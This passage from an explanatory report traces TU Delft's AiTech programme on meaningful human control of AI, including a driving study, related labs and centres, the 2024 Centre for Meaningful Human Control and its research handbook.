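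The one confirmed link is also hard to interpret, because the car followed a fixed path and had no understanding of its drivers. Well-tuned steering alone can apparently make drivers feel understood, so a survey of drivers cannot establish whether a car and its driver have compatible representations.

George and colleagues nevertheless drew three guidelines from the study, relying heavily on the drivers' written comments. Designers should make intervening effortless, communicate what the automation is going to do, and make clear who has authority. These guidelines partly supply the concrete guidance missing from the 2021 paper, but only for partially automated cars and on limited evidence.

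The properties have not become the standard approach, even at Delft. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) proposed a separate set of principles and a generic framework to align ways of putting the concept into practice that seemed to him to diverge. The driving study, which he co-wrote, mentions his framework but bases its questions on the four properties.

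Outside Delft, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cited the joint paper on accountability but described meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a "specific, actionable theory". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) returns to tracking and tracing, and treats it as an open question whose reasons a system should track. If a reason applies equally to everyone, a system can respond to it without responding to any particular person, so tracking that reason cannot settle who is responsible. The AiTech team had asked designers to identify the relevant people and their reasons when defining a system's moral domain, but left that choice to be made case by case.

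## Where does AiTech stand among TU Delft's later AI initiatives?

TU Delft began a much larger expansion in AI in 2020, two years after it launched AiTech. AiTech had close ties to the new programmes and lost some of its researchers to them, but it seems to have stayed separate until the Centre for Meaningful Human Control succeeded it in 2024.

### Twenty-four labs and 70 million euros

On 2 June 2020, the university started recruiting for its first eight AI Labs, with another sixteen to follow in 2020 and 2021, according to the Leiden-Delft-Erasmus university alliance's *TU Delft launches first eight TU Delft AI Labs* (2020). In each lab, half of the scientists do research in AI and half in another field, and they work together for at least five years. In AidroLab, for example, AI specialists and water management researchers try to improve flood forecasts for cities.

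The university also planned to double its budget for AI, data and digitalisation to 70 million euros a year. On its AI website, TU Delft calls the doubling an "ambition", and no accounts have surfaced showing whether it reached that figure.

The Executive Board then appointed Geert-Jan Houben, a professor of web information systems, as pro vice-rector for AI, data and digitalisation from 1 December 2020. He was to lead the TU Delft AI Initiative, which had started earlier that year to coordinate the university's AI work. In an interview with Delta in early 2021, Houben explained that "pro" meant he acted for the rector, with a mandate from the board but no seat on it. He planned to set up the labs in three rounds of eight, with 96 doctoral candidates in all, and said that more researchers had applied than the labs had room for.

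AiTech's founding budget was about 1 million euros a year, one seventieth of the university's target, but the ratio is misleading because the two budgets differ in scope. AiTech's budget paid mainly for eight postdocs, while the 70 million was for research and education across all eight faculties. The target was also double what the university already spent, so only about half of it was new money.

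It is fairer to compare AiTech with a single AI Lab. The 96 doctoral candidates average four per lab. Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *TU Delft appoints ‘Pro Vice-Rector’ of AI, Data and Digitalisation* reports that the university had also recruited 16 tenure-track researchers by the time it appointed Houben, which suggests two for each of the first eight labs. A lab therefore had about six new posts, slightly fewer than AiTech had planned. The labs' main advantage was that they had at least five years, compared with the two years AiTech had offered its postdocs.

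### AiTech and the AI Initiative

The university set up the AI Labs to speed up research with AI in fields such as medicine and water management, and a lab usually combined AI with one other field. AiTech instead studied who can control an AI system and answer for what it does, and it pursued that question across many applications.

One of the first eight labs, Transparent & Traceable AI in Human-AI Teamwork, partly overlapped with AiTech in subject. According to TU Delft, the lab set out to develop tools that help people and AI understand and complement each other. AiTech later made a similar proposal, that people and AI systems need compatible representations of their task.

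No known document places AiTech under the AI Initiative. TU Delft's *Delft Institutes*, a page on the Initiative's website, lists AiTech with thirteen other labs, institutes and initiatives. The list also includes the university's Robotics Institute and an AI programme at the start-up incubator YES!Delft, so it looks more like a directory than an organisation chart. In describing Houben's job, TU Delft's *Pro Vice Rector AI* mentions the labs but not AiTech.

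The two were nevertheless closely connected. Houben listed AiTech as an affiliation on the 2021 paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. In a December 2023 joint interview with David Abbink, by then AiTech's scientific director, Houben said that the research on meaningful human control was starting to reach the 24 labs, and that some of the postdocs who had laid its foundations had moved to positions in them (TU Delft, *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, 2023).

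### Shared people

AiTech's professors and postdocs also held posts in four other Delft organisations with related subjects.

| Organisation | Subject | People from AiTech |
|---|---|---|
| Delft Design for Values Institute (2017) | Building moral values into the design of technology | Jeroen van den Hoven and Catholijn Jonker, founders |
| FRAIM (2021) | The future of physical work | David Abbink, co-founder and scientific director |
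| Digital Ethics Centre (2022) | Fairness, safety and transparency of digital systems | Van den Hoven, scientific director; Jonker, co-director; Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, core researcher |
| HERALD Lab (one of the AI Labs) | Automated driving among other road users | Arkady Zgonnikov, co-director; Abbink and Cavalcante Siebert, associated faculty |

The HERALD Lab is the clearest example of AiTech's research continuing inside the larger programme. Its researchers combine machine learning with models of human thinking so that automated cars can interact responsibly with nearby drivers and pedestrians, as described in TU Delft's *HERALD Lab*. The lab's team list includes Zgonnikov, who had modelled drivers' decisions as an AiTech postdoc; Simeon Calvert, from the earlier driving project; and Ashwin George, a doctoral candidate who led the virtual reality driving experiment based on AiTech's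 four properties.

The Digital Ethics Centre took up AiTech's concern with turning values into technical requirements, but worked with outside organisations. At its launch, TU Delft announced work with UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, on handling data ethically, and with banks on detecting suspicious transactions without sacrificing privacy or equal treatment. The centre's researchers also wanted to know whether transparency means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment. TU Delft lists Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped formulate the tracking and tracing conditions, as a member of the core research team and Evgeni Aizenberg, a former AiTech postdoc, as an affiliate.

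Stefan Buijsman, who works on explainable AI at the Digital Ethics Centre, was also connected to AiTech. In its list of AiTech's output, TU Delft credits him with most of the programme's public outreach in 2021, including magazine columns on philosophy and AI. He was not an author of the joint paper. He may have held one of AiTech's eight postdoc posts, but no source gives his position there.

The Delft Design for Values Institute has a much wider subject than AiTech. Its website lists seventeen values, from privacy to sustainability, and fourteen areas of application, one of which is AI. AiTech deals mostly with responsibility in AI, robotics and transport.

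Among TU Delft's later AI initiatives, FRAIM differs most from AiTech in method. Abbink started it in spring 2021 with Jaimy Siebel, then director of RoboHouse, a robotics workshop on the Delft campus. According to TU Delft, workers often have little say over the technology that changes their jobs. For each project, FRAIM therefore sends an engineer, a designer, a work psychologist, an organisational scholar and a sector specialist to the workplace. Besides its nursing and baggage projects, FRAIM worked with engine repairers at KLM in 2022. These projects are closer to AiTech's aim of learning from systems in practice than the invented cases in AiTech's joint paper are. But FRAIM describes its goal as meaningful, just and viable work, without using the term "meaningful human control", so AiTech cannot simply count these projects as its own results.

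### From programme to institute

TU Delft called AiTech a "mission-oriented program" after its first symposium in 2019, and its full name in the 2021 paper is the AiTech Interdisciplinary Research Program on Meaningful Human Control. The earliest known use of "institute" is in computer scientist Alessandro Bozzon's abstract for his AiTech talk of 25 May 2022. Five weeks later, AiTech still called itself a programme on its news page. By November 2023, the university was also using "institute" in its news items.

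No formal decision behind the change is known. The university did announce such decisions for other bodies. In December 2022, for example, the Delft Design for Values Institute (2022) reported that it had been extended for 2023 to 2027 and that the Executive Board had appointed Ibo van de Poel to succeed van den Hoven as scientific director. No similar announcement is known for AiTech's status, its extension or Abbink's appointment.

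AiTech's name also continued to vary. TU Delft's staff profile *Luciano Cavalcante Siebert* calls it the "AiTech initiative", as did the organisers of the new centre's opening in 2024. "Institute" was probably an informal description, and it is weak evidence that AiTech gained new money or authority.

### The Centre for Meaningful Human Control

In December 2023, TU Delft expected to launch the Centre for Meaningful Human Control in spring 2024. By June 2024, the university was using the name and describing the centre as resulting from AiTech. The centre officially opened on 1 October 2024 at Mondai House of AI, a meeting place for AI on the Delft campus. About 100 researchers and practitioners attended, according to TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024).

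Abbink, Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov, all from AiTech, became the centre's three co-directors, with Abbink as scientific director. The AI Initiative helped host the event.

The morning covered academic questions and the afternoon practical ones, with speakers from the European Parliament, the Dutch vehicle authority and aviation research. The organisers also invited a critic, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, to give a keynote. His abstract, published by Mondai House of AI, suggested that meaningful human control may not achieve its own aims. Its theorists want to secure responsibility and prevent harm, but they usually concentrate on people's intentions and their ability to intervene. Himmelreich argued that knowledge matters more for responsibility, and that people who know an AI system outperforms them may prevent more harm by committing themselves to defer to it.

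The Delft theory can accommodate part of this objection. The tracing condition already requires somebody to understand the system, and neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to be able to intervene at every moment. Deference is harder to reconcile with AiTech's rule that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority to control a system. Someone who has promised not to intervene has given up part of that authority, so the designers would have to base that person's responsibility on the earlier decision to defer.

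### The research handbook

The opening coincided with the release of the first research handbook on the subject, which Abbink had expected in December 2023. *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Mecacci, Amoroso et al., 2024) brought together philosophers, lawyers, designers and engineers. Three of the six editors came from AiTech (Abbink, Cavalcante Siebert and van den Hoven) and two from the driving project (Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci). The sixth, Daniele Amoroso, worked at the University of Cagliari.

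The handbook's sixteen chapters cover transport, decision-support systems, health care and the military. In their introduction, Abbink and colleagues say they do not want to unify the debate or defend one notion of meaningful human control, so AiTech's four properties have no special standing in the handbook. The editors also warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car cannot be drunk. One chapter is about whether people can have too much control over technology.

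The introduction also explains why lawyers need an independent test of control. In law, being in control creates duties beforehand and accountability afterwards. A court or legislator therefore cannot declare somebody to be in control just to have someone to hold accountable. The editors cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when neither the car nor its operator braked in time. Only the operator was found liable, even though American safety investigators named Uber's poor safety culture as a key cause. The editors think the state's regulator arguably shared responsibility.

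### AiTech and the centre in 2025 and 2026

AiTech no longer appears to operate under its own name, although the university seems never to have announced its closure. The newest items on its news and output pages date from 2022, and no activity under its name has been found from after the centre opened. The centre says it consolidates AiTech's expertise, which implies a merger of some kind.

The three co-directors presumably still run the centre, since no announcement of a successor is known. Mondai House of AI's undated profile, *Meaningful Human Control Center*, lists no events, projects or publications, and no record of the centre's activities in 2025 or 2026 has been found elsewhere. The centre may be inactive, or its members may be publishing through their departments, as AiTech's researchers often did.

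Abbink said in the 2023 interview that the next task was to translate the properties into practical system design, which researchers in Delft and elsewhere had not yet done. He wanted experiments to show how changes in technology, manual work or an organisation alter people's sense of responsibility. That sense can be a poor guide, since people in earlier simulation studies held drivers responsible for crashes even when they knew that the drivers could not reasonably be blamed.

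The driving experiment published in 2026 fits this plan, but it began before the centre opened, so it is not clearly the centre's work. Other Delft research continued, including the framework Calvert published in 2025 and a doctoral thesis by S. K. Kuilman from the same year. Van den Hoven was still directing the Digital Ethics Centre, according to a profile that appears to date from 2025, published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague.
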